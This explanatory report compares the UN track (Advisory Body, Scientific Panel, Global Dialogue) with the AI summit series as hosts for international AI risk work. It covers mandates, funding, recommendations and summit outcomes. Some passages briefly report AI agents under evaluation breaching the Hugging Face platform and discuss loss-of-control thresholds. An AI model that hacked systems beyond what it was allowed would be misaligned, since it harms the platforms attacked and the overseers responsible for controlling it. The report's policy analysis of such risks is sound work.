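# New bodies or existing institutions for international AI risk functions: the UN track and the AI summits compared

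## Which international jobs on AI risk need a host, and what are the choices?

A small number of companies in a few countries build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and its effects cross borders, so governments have begun to do some of the work on AI risk jointly. They commission scientific assessments and hold regular policy talks. They also discuss how to report serious incidents to one another and, more tentatively, how to verify that states and companies keep their commitments. Each of these jobs is a risk function and needs a host, meaning an organisation or process that gives it a mandate, staff, money and procedures.

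Governments disagree about who should be the host. One track runs through the United Nations, where Secretary-General António Guterres convened a High-Level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body) in October 2023. The General Assembly later created a scientific panel of 40 experts (the UN Panel) and an annual political forum (the Global Dialogue). The other track is a series of summits that governments host in turn, starting at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The summits have their own scientific publication, the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report). Some governments would rather use existing organisations, and others want a new agency.

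### Seven functions, five of them about risk

The UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body drew up an early list of international jobs on AI risk in its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (December 2023). It named seven functions, left open whether single institutions or a network should perform them, and estimated how long their component tasks would take to set up.

| Function | What it would involve | About risk? | Estimated set-up time |
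|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assess regularly where AI is heading | Expert reports about every six months, horizon scanning, shared risk assessments | Yes, alongside benefits | 6–12 months |
| 2. Make governance efforts around the world compatible | A global framework that states endorse at the UN, regular policy talks | Partly | 6–24 months |
| 3. Develop and harmonise standards, safety and risk-management frameworks | Common standards, links among national AI safety institutes | Yes | 12–24 months |
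| 4. Help countries develop and use AI for economic and social benefit | Testing standards, liability rules, public-sector skills | No | 12–24 months |
| 5. Share talent, computing power, data and open-source models | Pooled research resources, on the pattern of the physics laboratory CERN | No | 12–24 months |
| 6. Monitor risks, report incidents, coordinate emergency response | Reporting modelled on nuclear safety and disease surveillance | Yes | 36 months |
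| 7. Secure compliance and accountability through norms | Non-binding and perhaps binding rules, verification | Yes, where the rules concern safety | 24–36 months |

The estimates rise with the power over states that a function needs. Inspectors need a government to give them access, while experts can write a report without anyone's permission. Function 6 is hard to place because it combines tasks that need different amounts of power. Incident reporting needs little more than an agreed form and somewhere to send it, but the Advisory Body's idea of emergency response included "off-switches". *AI Global Governance* (Canales, McDonald and Barber, 2024), a study for two civil-society groups, proposes starting with scientific research, risk monitoring and coordination, and building more consensus before attempting the rest.

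Even the easiest function, a scientific panel, took longer than the Advisory Body guessed. UN member states agreed to create it in September 2024, and the General Assembly appointed its members about 17 months later, in February 2026. The Panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

### What a host supplies

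A host supplies a mandate, members, a secretariat, money and decision rules. The UN Panel is a good example because governments had to negotiate most of these publicly. The main source is its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025).

A body's mandate determines what it may do. The General Assembly told the Panel to synthesise existing research in one annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and allowed it to add thematic briefs when it deems them necessary. It excluded military matters from the Panel's scope.

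Membership determines whose views are represented. The Panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country or employer. The Secretary-General proposed the members and the General Assembly appointed them. In many other organisations, the members are governments, and the experts work for those governments.

A secretariat is the permanent staff who organise meetings, help with papers and keep records. The UN's *FAQ* on the Panel describes a secretariat coordinated by the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, with people from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO. The General Assembly provided no new budget. It asked the Secretary-General to find support "within existing resources and mandates" and encouraged voluntary contributions, which must be public.

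Decision rules determine who must agree before a body publishes anything, and the General Assembly did not set them for the UN's AI Panel. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, attributes this to political expediency. He says governments could not agree on detailed principles, so the Panel's chairs have to write the procedures. He contrasts the Panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where governments help to set the questions, review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers. That gives governments a stake in the result, but an IPCC assessment cycle takes six to seven years.

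The Panel could have had the same name and subject but worked very differently. An Oxford proposal, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), would have given it an advisory council of 40 member states alongside a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts. According to Oweke, developing countries also wanted governments to have some link to the Panel, while richer countries fervently opposed any channel for government influence.

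### Five kinds of host

- A new treaty organisation. States negotiate a founding treaty, ratify it and fund the result. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which dates from 1957 and has its own statute, governing board and inspectors, is the example that advocates of an AI agency usually reach for.
- A new body inside the UN. The General Assembly passes a resolution, nobody has to ratify anything, and the UN lends staff and procedures. The UN Panel is one.
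- An existing UN agency. Its member states add AI to the work it already does. The ITU, which deals with telecommunications, could take on more AI standards this way.
- A club of states. Membership is selective and existing members decide whom to admit. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an AI policy observatory, and the Advisory Body borrowed the OECD's definition of AI for its interim report.
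- A summit series without a permanent organisation. A government volunteers, chooses the themes, runs the event and hands over to the next. The AI summits work like this. Switzerland will hold the fifth on 21 and 22 June 2027, with prosperity and trustworthy use as its two priorities, according to BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a notice from the Swiss communications office. The United Arab Emirates follows in 2028, as Digital Watch reported in *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

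### "New or existing" is partly a false choice

Governments can use both new and existing institutions as hosts, though the debate often treats them as alternatives. The Advisory Body's terms of reference invited recommendations on "a new international agency" but also told it to avoid duplication and respect current UN structures. In its interim report, the Advisory Body said that existing institutions were necessary but insufficient, and that new and old ones could form nodes in a network.

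The United States government disagreed in its written feedback on that report, which is in the same UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body file. It called new UN mechanisms premature and preferred to strengthen existing institutions sector by sector, with the Food and Agriculture Organization looking at AI in food security and the World Meteorological Organization at AI in forecasting. It also argued that the IPCC succeeded because climate researchers already agreed on a good deal, whereas AI researchers do not agree even on what counts as evidence about future systems, so an AI panel would report its members' intuitions. That objection would apply equally to a panel at the OECD or at a summit, because it concerns the function itself.

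In August 2025 the General Assembly established a new panel "within the United Nations". The Assembly's own record shows that it did so without a vote. The Panel has a new mandate and new members but relies on borrowed staff and existing funds, so it fits neither side of the argument over new or existing institutions. A more useful question is which of the five things governments want to create, and which they would accept from existing institutions.

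The same mixture appeared in September 2026, when 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). ("Frontier" models are the most advanced ones.) They asked UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". They did not name a host. According to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, a Romanian report that relays Politico, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, preferred something like the IAEA within the UN. He wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because of the UN label. His Norwegian co-sponsor, Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre, looked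 to the G7 and G20 groups of large economies as more focused forums.

### One request, three hosts

Suppose testers find that a new model can break into well-defended computer networks with little human help, and governments want a shared judgement on the danger within three months.

No government can order a thematic brief from the UN Panel, which decides for itself when to issue one. A worried government could press for a brief when the Panel's chairs hear the General Assembly's views, which happens up to twice a year. A working group of Panel members would write it, with outside experts if they wished. No UN office could stop it, since the UN exempts the Panel's findings from review or approval. The developer would be more likely to obstruct the work, by withholding the model. The Advisory Body had wanted arrangements with companies on access to information, but the General Assembly included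 none in the resolution. The Panel also could not assess what an army might do with the model, because its work is limited to non-military matters. Every member state would receive the brief, but would not have to accept it.

Three months is realistic on this route, at least for some questions. On 21 September 2026 the Panel published its first brief, on the breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating. The press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), describes the text as an advance unedited version. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, the hack ran from May to July, so the brief came out less than three months after it ended. But the brief covered a past incident, and the Panel's mandate is to synthesise existing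 research, which may not exist for an unreleased model. Oweke also points out that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

Any government could make the same request to a summit host, but the host could ignore it because no charter obliges it to respond. Summits are also far apart. PTI's *Switzerland to Host 2027 Global AI Summit in Geneva* (2026) gave 16 to 20 February 2026 as the dates of the New Delhi summit, and the Geneva summit comes 16 months later. If the testers had made their discovery in March 2026, leaders would have waited 15 months to discuss it at a summit. A keen host could act sooner by asking the Safety Report's writers for a special assessment, or by turning to the national institutes that test advanced AI, some of which have access to models that the UN Panel lacks. The developer's home government could still hold back its test results. If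 the host wanted a joint statement, any government could decline to sign, and the statement would carry weight only with the governments that signed.

A new agency could be the strongest of the three or useless, depending on a treaty that does not exist. The treaty could let any member state demand an assessment, or make one automatic once a model passes a set capability threshold, which is roughly what the 22 signatories have in mind. The agency's own technical staff would write the assessment, with a legal right to examine the model if the treaty granted one. A governing board might be able to block publication, depending on its voting rules. Member states would have to accept the finding as far as the treaty bound them. A state's surest way to block all this is not to join, and neither the United States nor China had signed even the September call when Politico covered it. The agency would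 also come too late to assess a model that exists today. The Advisory Body allowed three years to set up monitoring and verification, and its estimate for the much easier job of scientific assessment proved optimistic.

Governments that already trust each other don't need to look for a host. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, warned that AI able to greatly enhance cyberattacks was months from public release, according to *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away* (Stanciuc, 2026). This warning is close to the judgement in the example. But a government outside the alliance has to rely on other countries' intelligence services, with little means of checking what they say.

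### Timeline, 2023 to 2027

- October–November 2023: Guterres convenes the Advisory Body. The United Kingdom hosts the first AI summit at Bletchley Park, where governments commission the Safety Report.
- December 2023: The Advisory Body publishes its interim report with the seven functions.
- May 2024: South Korea hosts the second summit, in Seoul.
- September 2024: The Advisory Body publishes its final report. UN member states adopt the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, and with it the decision to create a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI.
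- February 2025: France hosts the third summit, in Paris.
- 26 August 2025: The General Assembly establishes the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue.
- February 2026: The Panel's members begin their three-year term on 12 February, a date that Leila Minkara of the UN's Washington information centre gives. India hosts the fourth summit, in New Delhi.
- July 2026: The Panel releases its preliminary report on 1 July, and the Global Dialogue holds its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July.
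- 21 September 2026: The Panel publishes its first thematic brief, and 22 leaders and ministers call for states to explore a new international institution.
- 2027: Switzerland hosts the fifth summit on 21 and 22 June, and the Global Dialogue moves to New York. In September UN member states begin their review of the Global Digital Compact, where they may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

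## What did the UN's Advisory Body propose, and what became of it?

Guterres convened the Advisory Body for twelve months from 26 October 2023. He selected its 39 members, from 33 countries, out of over 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They included people from government, companies and civil society, but all served in a personal capacity, so their conclusions did not commit anyone else. The Body called its final report a majority consensus and did not expect any member to endorse every point.

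The Advisory Body's members finished the interim report in under two months, consulted more than 2,000 people over five months and wrote the final report in under three months. In *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals*, the 19 September 2024 press release that accompanied the final report, they promised "light institutional mechanisms" to complement what others were already doing.

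### Three gaps, and a count of 118 countries

The Advisory Body identified gaps in representation, coordination and implementation. Its main evidence on representation was that 118 of the UN's 193 member states had joined none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, while seven states had joined all of them.

The 118 countries that had joined none of the initiatives counted were unevenly spread across regions. They included 48 of 54 countries in Africa, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one in Eastern Europe. There were none in the group of Western European and other states.

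But the result depends heavily on the sample. The Advisory Body counted participation in seven initiatives: the OECD's AI principles and the G20's (both 2019), the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024), a 2022 declaration by ministers of the Global Partnership on AI, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, the Bletchley Declaration (2023) and the Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024). It left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024. Nearly every country belongs to UNESCO and the General Assembly, so including those texts would have brought the 118 down to about zero. The Advisory Body also left out regional initiatives and did not count a country as involved just because the European Union or the African Union was.

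We can learn very little from the number of countries that joined all seven initiatives. One of the initiatives is a statement by the G7, so only the G7's seven member countries could have joined them all.

A narrower version of the claim still holds. By mid-2024, most developing countries had not signed any of the main AI texts that rich countries had negotiated among themselves. The Advisory Body's members thought this was a practical problem as well as unfair, because developers can move to countries that have no part in the rules, which gives governments elsewhere a reason to weaken their own.

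The members found that the UN's own work on AI was scattered. Of the 57 UN entities surveyed in February 2024, 44 replied, reporting 50 documents on AI governance. None of the AI-specific documents they listed was binding. The members also pointed out that each agency deals with a specialised ministry in its member states. UNESCO, for example, works with education and culture ministries, and the ITU with telecommunications ministries. This is an obstacle to giving an existing agency responsibility for all of AI, because its usual contacts in each government would handle only a small part of the subject.

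The implementation gap is the difference between what governments promise on AI and what they do. The Advisory Body's members blamed it on weak follow-up and, in poorer countries, a shortage of skills, computing power and money.

### The seven recommendations

| Recommendation | What it would do | New, extended or connecting? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. International scientific panel | Publish an annual report on capabilities, opportunities and risks, quarterly digests on AI for development, and ad hoc reports on new risks | New body |
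| 2. Policy dialogue | Bring governments and others together twice a year to compare policies, discuss the panel's reports and share serious incidents voluntarily | New series of meetings, attached to existing UN ones |
| 3. AI standards exchange | Keep a register of definitions and standards, and look for gaps | Connects existing standards organisations |
| 4. Capacity development network | Train officials and give researchers access to computing power and data | Connects training centres affiliated with the UN |
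| 5. Global fund for AI | Pay for computing, data and testing tools in countries that lack them | New fund with its own governing board |
| 6. Global AI data framework | Agree principles and model contracts for the data that developers use to train AI | Extends the work of an existing body, such as the UN Commission on International Trade Law |
| 7. AI office | Support the other six and advise the Secretary-General | New unit inside the existing UN Secretariat |

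Few of these would be separate organisations. The standards exchange shows the preference for connecting existing bodies. The members counted 117 AI standards from the main international standards organisations by June 2024, up from three in 2018, and found no agreed definitions of basic terms such as "safety" and "fairness". They suggested that these organisations jointly lead a standards summit and then meet every year. They did not want the UN to write more standards.

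The fund would have been the most expensive item. The members estimated that building AI capacity in poorer countries would take $350 million to $1 billion a year, including donated computing power and other in-kind help.

The recommendations focus more on sharing the benefits of AI than the interim report's seven functions did. The network, the fund and the data framework are mainly about access. The panel, the dialogue and the standards exchange address risk, but they can only inform governments or bring them together. Little remains of the interim report's sixth function, on monitoring and emergencies, except the voluntary sharing of incidents at the dialogue, and no recommendation covers compliance. The members discussed these harder jobs as work for an agency, but they did not recommend creating one.

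### Why an office and not an agency

The Advisory Body's reasoning was partly political. It concluded from its consultations that the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce "has not been made thus far", and that member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. So it asked what the UN could realistically achieve within a year.

A small office met that test because it could use funding and administrative procedures that governments had already agreed, and borrow staff from UN agencies. One office could also serve the panel, the dialogue and the networks more cheaply than several secretariats could. It would report to the Secretary-General, which would keep any single agency from controlling it. The members expected technical breakthroughs and wanted an office already in place that could adapt to them. Their plans for its first year included work on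 how different countries set risk thresholds for AI.

The members then considered, under the heading "An international AI agency?", whether older agencies offered a model. They started with the IAEA, which helps countries use nuclear energy peacefully in exchange for guarantees that they will not build weapons. They thought this bargain would transfer badly to AI. Nuclear energy depends on particular materials, and states control much of the supply, whereas the most powerful AI is spread across industry as well as states and can be used for almost anything. Nuclear weapons are also expensive to build and difficult to hide, and the members expected AI weapons to be neither.

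They also had doubts about aviation as a model. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards for a mature technology whose civilian uses are easy to separate from military ones, and it relies on national regulators that are already competent. Finance seemed more promising. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to combat money laundering. It is not based on a treaty, but countries review one another's compliance, and those that ignore its recommendations damage their reputations.

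The members said that their view would change if the risks became "more serious, and more concentrated". They suggested several possible thresholds:

- the prospect that someone will develop AI systems that people cannot control or contain
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state
- signs of "superintelligence", which they said was absent from the systems of 2024

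If governments then wanted an agency, it could set safety standards, monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents, verify that states meet their obligations and coordinate emergency responses.

The members acknowledged that waiting for a threshold is risky, because AI moves so fast that a response which starts when the threat appears may come too late. They proposed a "watching brief", in which the scientific panel would commission research on the question and the dialogue could become a place to share information about incidents. Member states would still decide whether to start negotiating.

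This answer is weaker than it looks because the thresholds are vague and nobody has the job of declaring that AI has crossed one. In September 2026 the UN Panel announced, in the title of its press release on the Hugging Face breach, that the main risk factors for loss of control had come together that year. Governments could disagree about whether those risk factors amount to the "prospect" the members had in mind, and nothing in the final report would settle the disagreement.

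The comparison with nuclear energy is also stronger than the members suggested. In a footnote to a different chapter, they noted that while any given AI system gets cheaper over time, the most advanced systems get more expensive, and that these are arguably the most important to control. If that is right, few organisations can build such systems, and they need large data centres that would be hard to hide from inspectors. Copies of a finished model would be much harder to find, since running a model takes far less equipment than training it.

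### What critics of the interim report wanted

Some critics thought the interim report included too little about risk assessment. The Royal Society's *The United Nations' role in international AI governance* summarises a workshop on 28 February 2024, which the Advisory Body co-hosted. Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft took part, along with academics and campaigners. The paper calls for more detail on the risk assessments' purpose, timescales, indicators and intended readers. It also says the Advisory Body's members had not made clear what an AI incident is, for example whether a self-driving car crash is an AI incident or a transport incident. It was also unclear whether companies should report near misses and what the UN would do with the reports it received.

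The members took up some of this in the final report. They added ad hoc reports on new risks to the panel's tasks, surveyed around 350 experts about risk, and named scientists, governments and the public as the panel's intended readers. They did not really answer the questions about incidents, but suggested that future policy workshops could discuss thresholds for tracking and reporting. The workshop had also warned that AI companies, unlike airlines, can enter the market without sharing safety information. The members hoped companies would share more, but did not propose requiring it.

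A second complaint was that the proposals were too weak, or at least included too little technical capacity. Apollo Research (2024), a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, asked for a UN AI Observatory with technical staff. The Observatory would have improved the science of testing, given national AI safety institutes a protected channel for exchanging information, and tracked harms and near misses worldwide. Apollo Research also suggested that a team at the Observatory could serve as the secretariat for the AI summits, which would have joined the UN and summit tracks early.

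Apollo had an interest, since testing is its business, but it had found a real gap. The Advisory Body did not recommend an observatory. Its panel would offer researchers a "safe harbour" for exchanging ideas, but would mostly summarise other people's research. Members answered the charge of weakness as they had for the office, by saying that governments would not pay for more and that the calculation would change if the risks grew.

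Other critics feared that the UN would do too much. In *Should the UN govern global AI?*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2024) accepted that the UN can bring together more countries than the OECD or the G7. But they argued that it should not displace other efforts, and that a single governing body should not be the goal for the foreseeable future. They also noted that setting up bodies like the IAEA took decades.

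The members largely agreed with this. They wrote that global governance of every aspect of AI was impossible and undesirable, and they described the UN as an "enabling connector" among the OECD, the G7, the AI summits and others. They credited the summits with helping 20 to 30 countries align on safety but complained that the membership kept changing. Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but not the Seoul Ministerial Statement six months later. The members argued that the UN could be a stable home for discussion alongside the summits. They also wanted the panel to build on the scientific report the United Kingdom had commissioned, which became the Safety Report.

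These intentions were sensible, but even with a partnership, a UN panel that reports on AI risk every year does much the same job as the Safety Report.

The Advisory Body recommended a data framework in response to one criticism of its interim report. Respondents said that the report paid too little attention to how companies obtain training data, and to how this threatens rights and concentrates economic power.

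### What member states did with the recommendations

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024, three days after the final report came out. Diplomats had been negotiating it for months, and a revised draft from June, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), already listed international AI governance as an objective. So the final report cannot be the source of everything the two texts share. The Advisory Body's members had more chance to influence the Compact through the interim report and their regular briefings for governments.

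In the adopted text, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, only the panel and the dialogue became firm commitments. The other five recommendations came out much weaker:

- Standards exchange: member states called on standards organisations to work together, but created no exchange.
- Capacity network: they encouraged partnerships and promised to use existing UN mechanisms.
- Global fund: they asked the Secretary-General to develop voluntary financing options that took the recommendation into account, for the General Assembly to consider at its session ending in September 2025.
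- Data framework: they asked an existing UN commission on science and technology for development to set up a working group on data governance. It has until the Assembly session ending in September 2027 to report. Its subject is data in general, which is much wider than training data for AI.
- AI office: they asked the Secretary-General to propose an office that would absorb an existing one in the Secretariat. The present Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies has to deal with much else besides AI.

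The fund's reliance on voluntary contributions matters a good deal. The Advisory Body had found that private companies had given the Joint SDG Fund, an existing UN fund for development projects, a total of $83,155 since 2017, with nothing in 2023 or in 2024 up to the time of writing.

Member states still had to agree on how the panel and the dialogue would work. The Compact provided for one developed and one developing country to lead these talks, and Spain and Costa Rica did so. According to the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, they held the first informal consultation on 17 January 2025, issued a first full draft on 19 March and had reached its fifth reading by 12 May. The General Assembly adopted the result, resolution A/RES/79/325, on 26 August. In the Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, who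 had led the Advisory Body's research, calls the process "arduous", which she attributes to the high stakes and governments' differing views.

The UN General Assembly adopted the panel mostly as proposed. Its size is within the Advisory Body's suggested range of 30 to 50 members. The main change was in who controls it. The Advisory Body had wanted the panel's members chosen much as its own had been, and the Secretary-General to review whether the panel should continue, but the General Assembly gave itself the final say on both. It also replaced the quarterly digests and ad hoc reports with the optional thematic briefs. This freed the experts from a regular duty to write about AI for development, but it also removed the explicit instruction to report on new risks as they emerge. Excluding military AI was a smaller change, because the Advisory Body had already wanted its proposed AI office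 to focus on civilian uses.

The Assembly cut back the dialogue more. The Advisory Body had proposed two meetings a year, one of them focused on risk. The Assembly provided for one a year, lasting no more than two days, and tied its purpose to development and closing digital divides. It also added a requirement that the chairs of the 2027 meeting consult governments and try to agree on priorities for international AI governance, which will feed into that year's review of the Compact.

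The sharing of serious incidents disappeared from the text and is not among the seven topics the Assembly listed for the Dialogue. A government can still describe an incident there under the topic of safe and trustworthy AI, but the Assembly gave nobody the task of receiving such reports. A government with an urgent report might also have to wait a year for the next meeting.

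## How do the AI summits and the UN's Global Dialogue compare as political forums?

The first two AI summits drew specific promises about advanced AI from a small group of governments and companies. The next two attracted many more countries and ended with broader, weaker texts. The UN's Global Dialogue has met once, in July 2026, and has so far produced a summary by its two chairs. Neither forum can pass binding rules, so they are best compared by what participants have promised and what happened to those promises.

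### Bletchley and Seoul: few guests, one subject

Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) call the first two summits successful in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo they wrote shortly before the Paris summit. Some of them were judging their own work, since Henry de Zoete led the British government's preparations for Bletchley and Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report that governments commissioned there.

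The British government wanted the Bletchley summit to address the risks of the most advanced models. It invited ministers from 27 countries, including China, and from the European Union, and all of them signed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023. The next day, a smaller group of leaders agreed on a further statement about safety testing.

The declaration imposed no obligations. The lasting results were the Safety Report and a new kind of government institute that tests advanced AI. The United Kingdom and the United States set up the first two institutes around the time of the summit. The American one, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was still expanding in May 2026, when it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).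 Its future role is less certain. In June 2026 President Trump set up a voluntary scheme that gives the federal government up to 30 days of access to new models before release, and he put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge.

South Korea and the United Kingdom jointly organised the second summit in May 2024. They kept the Bletchley guest list and format, with a day for ministers and a virtual meeting for the smaller group of leaders. The agenda expanded slightly to include the benefits of advanced AI as well as its risks. Three Bletchley signatories, including China, did not endorse the ministers' statement.

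The main result of the Seoul summit was a set of company pledges called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen developers from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including one from China, initially signed them. The companies promised to publish frameworks by the Paris summit explaining what level of severe risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

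Velasco and colleagues think the regular meetings were essential to this. A company that has promised to present a document at the next summit, in front of heads of government, has a reason to write it. They also believe that the summits strengthened the safety teams inside AI companies, which is plausible but hard to check from outside. The summits' later effect on regulation is easier to see. The drafters of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on the voluntary Seoul commitments, and companies can use that code to show that they comply with EU law, which a regulator can enforce.

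The leaders at Seoul also backed cooperation among the new testing institutes. By early 2025 the safety institute network included nine countries (Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the European AI Office, but not China. Velasco and colleagues warn that if the summits relied heavily on the network, China might feel excluded and lose interest in attending.

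### Paris and New Delhi: many guests, many subjects

France hosted the third summit, the AI Action Summit, in February 2025, with India as co-chair. The French government added tracks on the future of work and on innovation and culture, set up working groups before the event, and expected more than 90 countries to take part. Velasco and colleagues saw the appeal of this wider scope but feared that it would bring in a much larger group of technology companies and draw the series into other debates, such as how to regulate social media.

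About 60 countries and organisations, including China, signed the Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The American Vice-President, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation in his speech. The two governments therefore had different reasons for refusing, and a stronger text on safety might have persuaded the British while making American agreement even less likely.

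The Paris summit had some lasting results, including Current AI, a foundation that funds AI projects in the public interest. The summit was also the deadline for the safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul. Many of the companies published one, but governments had not assigned anyone to assess the frameworks' quality.

India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026 and focused it on development, access and adoption. About 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the New Delhi declaration. They included China and both governments that had refused to sign in Paris.

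This apparent recovery required little of the signatories, since the initiatives listed in the text are voluntary. The head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said at the same summit that his government rejected global governance of AI. Companies also made new commitments to share insights into how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. Both are worth having, but a company could keep them without ever deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release.

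### Why the subject moved

The change is visible in the titles the hosts chose, from the AI Safety Summit in 2023 to the AI Action Summit in 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in 2026. A host can change the subject because nobody has the authority to stop it. The host also decides whom to invite and has the final say over what the summit is meant to deliver. The summits have no permanent staff to remind a new host what governments promised at the previous one.

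Velasco and colleagues observe that each summit has largely followed its host's national priorities. They explain that governments might tolerate this because a prime minister who can shape a summit will put effort into it, and the host's negotiators can use the publicity to get promises from the guests. If governments fixed the agenda in advance, they might lose some of the high-level attention that made the early summits productive.

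Host control made the shift possible, but other factors probably contributed. The United States changed government three weeks before the Paris summit, and the new administration was much less interested in international agreements on safety. The longer guest lists must have mattered too, because a country with no advanced AI developer usually has more to gain from access to the technology than from testing agreements between the United Kingdom and the United States.

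No single government controls the Global Dialogue's agenda, yet the diplomats who run it also give much of its time to opportunities and access. This suggests that taking the agenda away from summit hosts would not necessarily bring back the Bletchley summit's focus on safety, particularly if every country had an equal say in the new agenda.

### A design for keeping the summits on advanced AI

Velasco and colleagues wanted the summit series to stay focused on advanced AI, which they define as systems at least as capable as the most powerful ones today, because no other forum concentrated on these systems. They also recognised that a summit only about danger would put off governments that care more about the benefits, and that inviting only a few countries would make it look like a rich countries' club.

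The memo proposes splitting each summit into two tracks. In Track 1, a core group would handle the governance of advanced AI, negotiating on risks that cross borders and on making national rules compatible. The leading AI companies would also attend, possibly as observers. Countries would qualify for the core group through criteria such as their AI capabilities, their legal authority over leading developers, their concentration of experts or their AI regulation. The memo suggests 16 possible members: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Track 2 would be open to many more countries and would discuss how advanced AI could serve the public interest.

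The table sets out the memo's options for running such a series, with what governments have announced for Geneva in June 2027.

| Element | Options considered | Recommendation | Geneva, June 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Fixed rotation; bidding; rotation among regions; joint hosts | Core members bid and vote, rotating among regions where possible, two years ahead | Switzerland volunteered; the United Arab Emirates follows in 2028 |
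| Secretariat | Host with a small working group; core team kept between summits; permanent independent staff | Small core team that could grow later | The Swiss government organises the event |
| Participants | Host chooses; fixed membership; core group plus guests; open to all | Two tracks, with a core group for advanced AI | The host invites |
| Agenda | Host decides; parallel workstreams; three successive hosts plan together; steering committee | Three successive hosts plan together, and a core-group committee sets the Track 1 agenda | Swiss priorities are prosperity and trustworthy use |
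| Frequency | Yearly with continuing work; about every six months; yearly with an interim meeting | Yearly with an interim meeting of ministers and technical experts | 16 months after New Delhi |

The recommendations are a compromise between continuity and the host's freedom. A permanent secretariat, for instance, would keep the best records and could track whether governments and companies fulfil their promises. But it would need funding and a home, and the choice of home is political. China, which is not an OECD member, might not trust a secretariat housed there. A small core team would avoid some of that dispute but would be less independent of the host.

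Geneva follows the memo most closely on advance notice, since governments already know who will host in 2027 and 2028. In most other respects the old arrangement continues. The gap between summits has grown each time, from between six and seven months before Seoul to about nine before Paris, 12 before New Delhi and 16 before Geneva. Neither Swiss priority is specifically about advanced AI, although trustworthy use could include it. Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reports that at the Global Dialogue the minister, Albert Rösti, called for a people-centred, "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process for AI governance in general.

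In their memo, Velasco and colleagues say the choice of host should favour neutral venues so that the major AI powers keep coming. Switzerland is the obvious example, but they would let only core members host, and Switzerland is not among the 16 they suggest. Their list also includes no country in Africa or Latin America, which would make it hard to rotate hosting among regions.

A bigger problem is that the memo leaves hosts with the final say over what their summits deliver. The core group could put safety commitments on the agenda, but a host with other priorities could still leave them out of the results. Velasco and colleagues come close to conceding this when they write that sustained political will matters more than any particular design. The design would help a group of governments that already wanted to keep working on advanced AI. It's much less clear that it could create such a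 group now, because the track needs the United States as a core member and the American government has rejected the idea of global governance.

### What the General Assembly told the Dialogue to do

The Global Dialogue has a firmer basis than the summits because the General Assembly created it and set its timetable. Its mandate is modest. As the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* describes it, governments and others meet to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons, and hold open discussions on AI governance.

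A stronger draft resolution from June 2025 would have had the President of the General Assembly appoint two diplomats to lead consultations on a separate resolution on AI governance, for governments to adopt before the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact (United Nations, 2025). Negotiators replaced this provision in July, according to *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, a notice from CADE, a project that follows digital diplomacy for civil society. In the final version, the chairs of the 2027 session must instead seek "common understandings" among governments on priorities.

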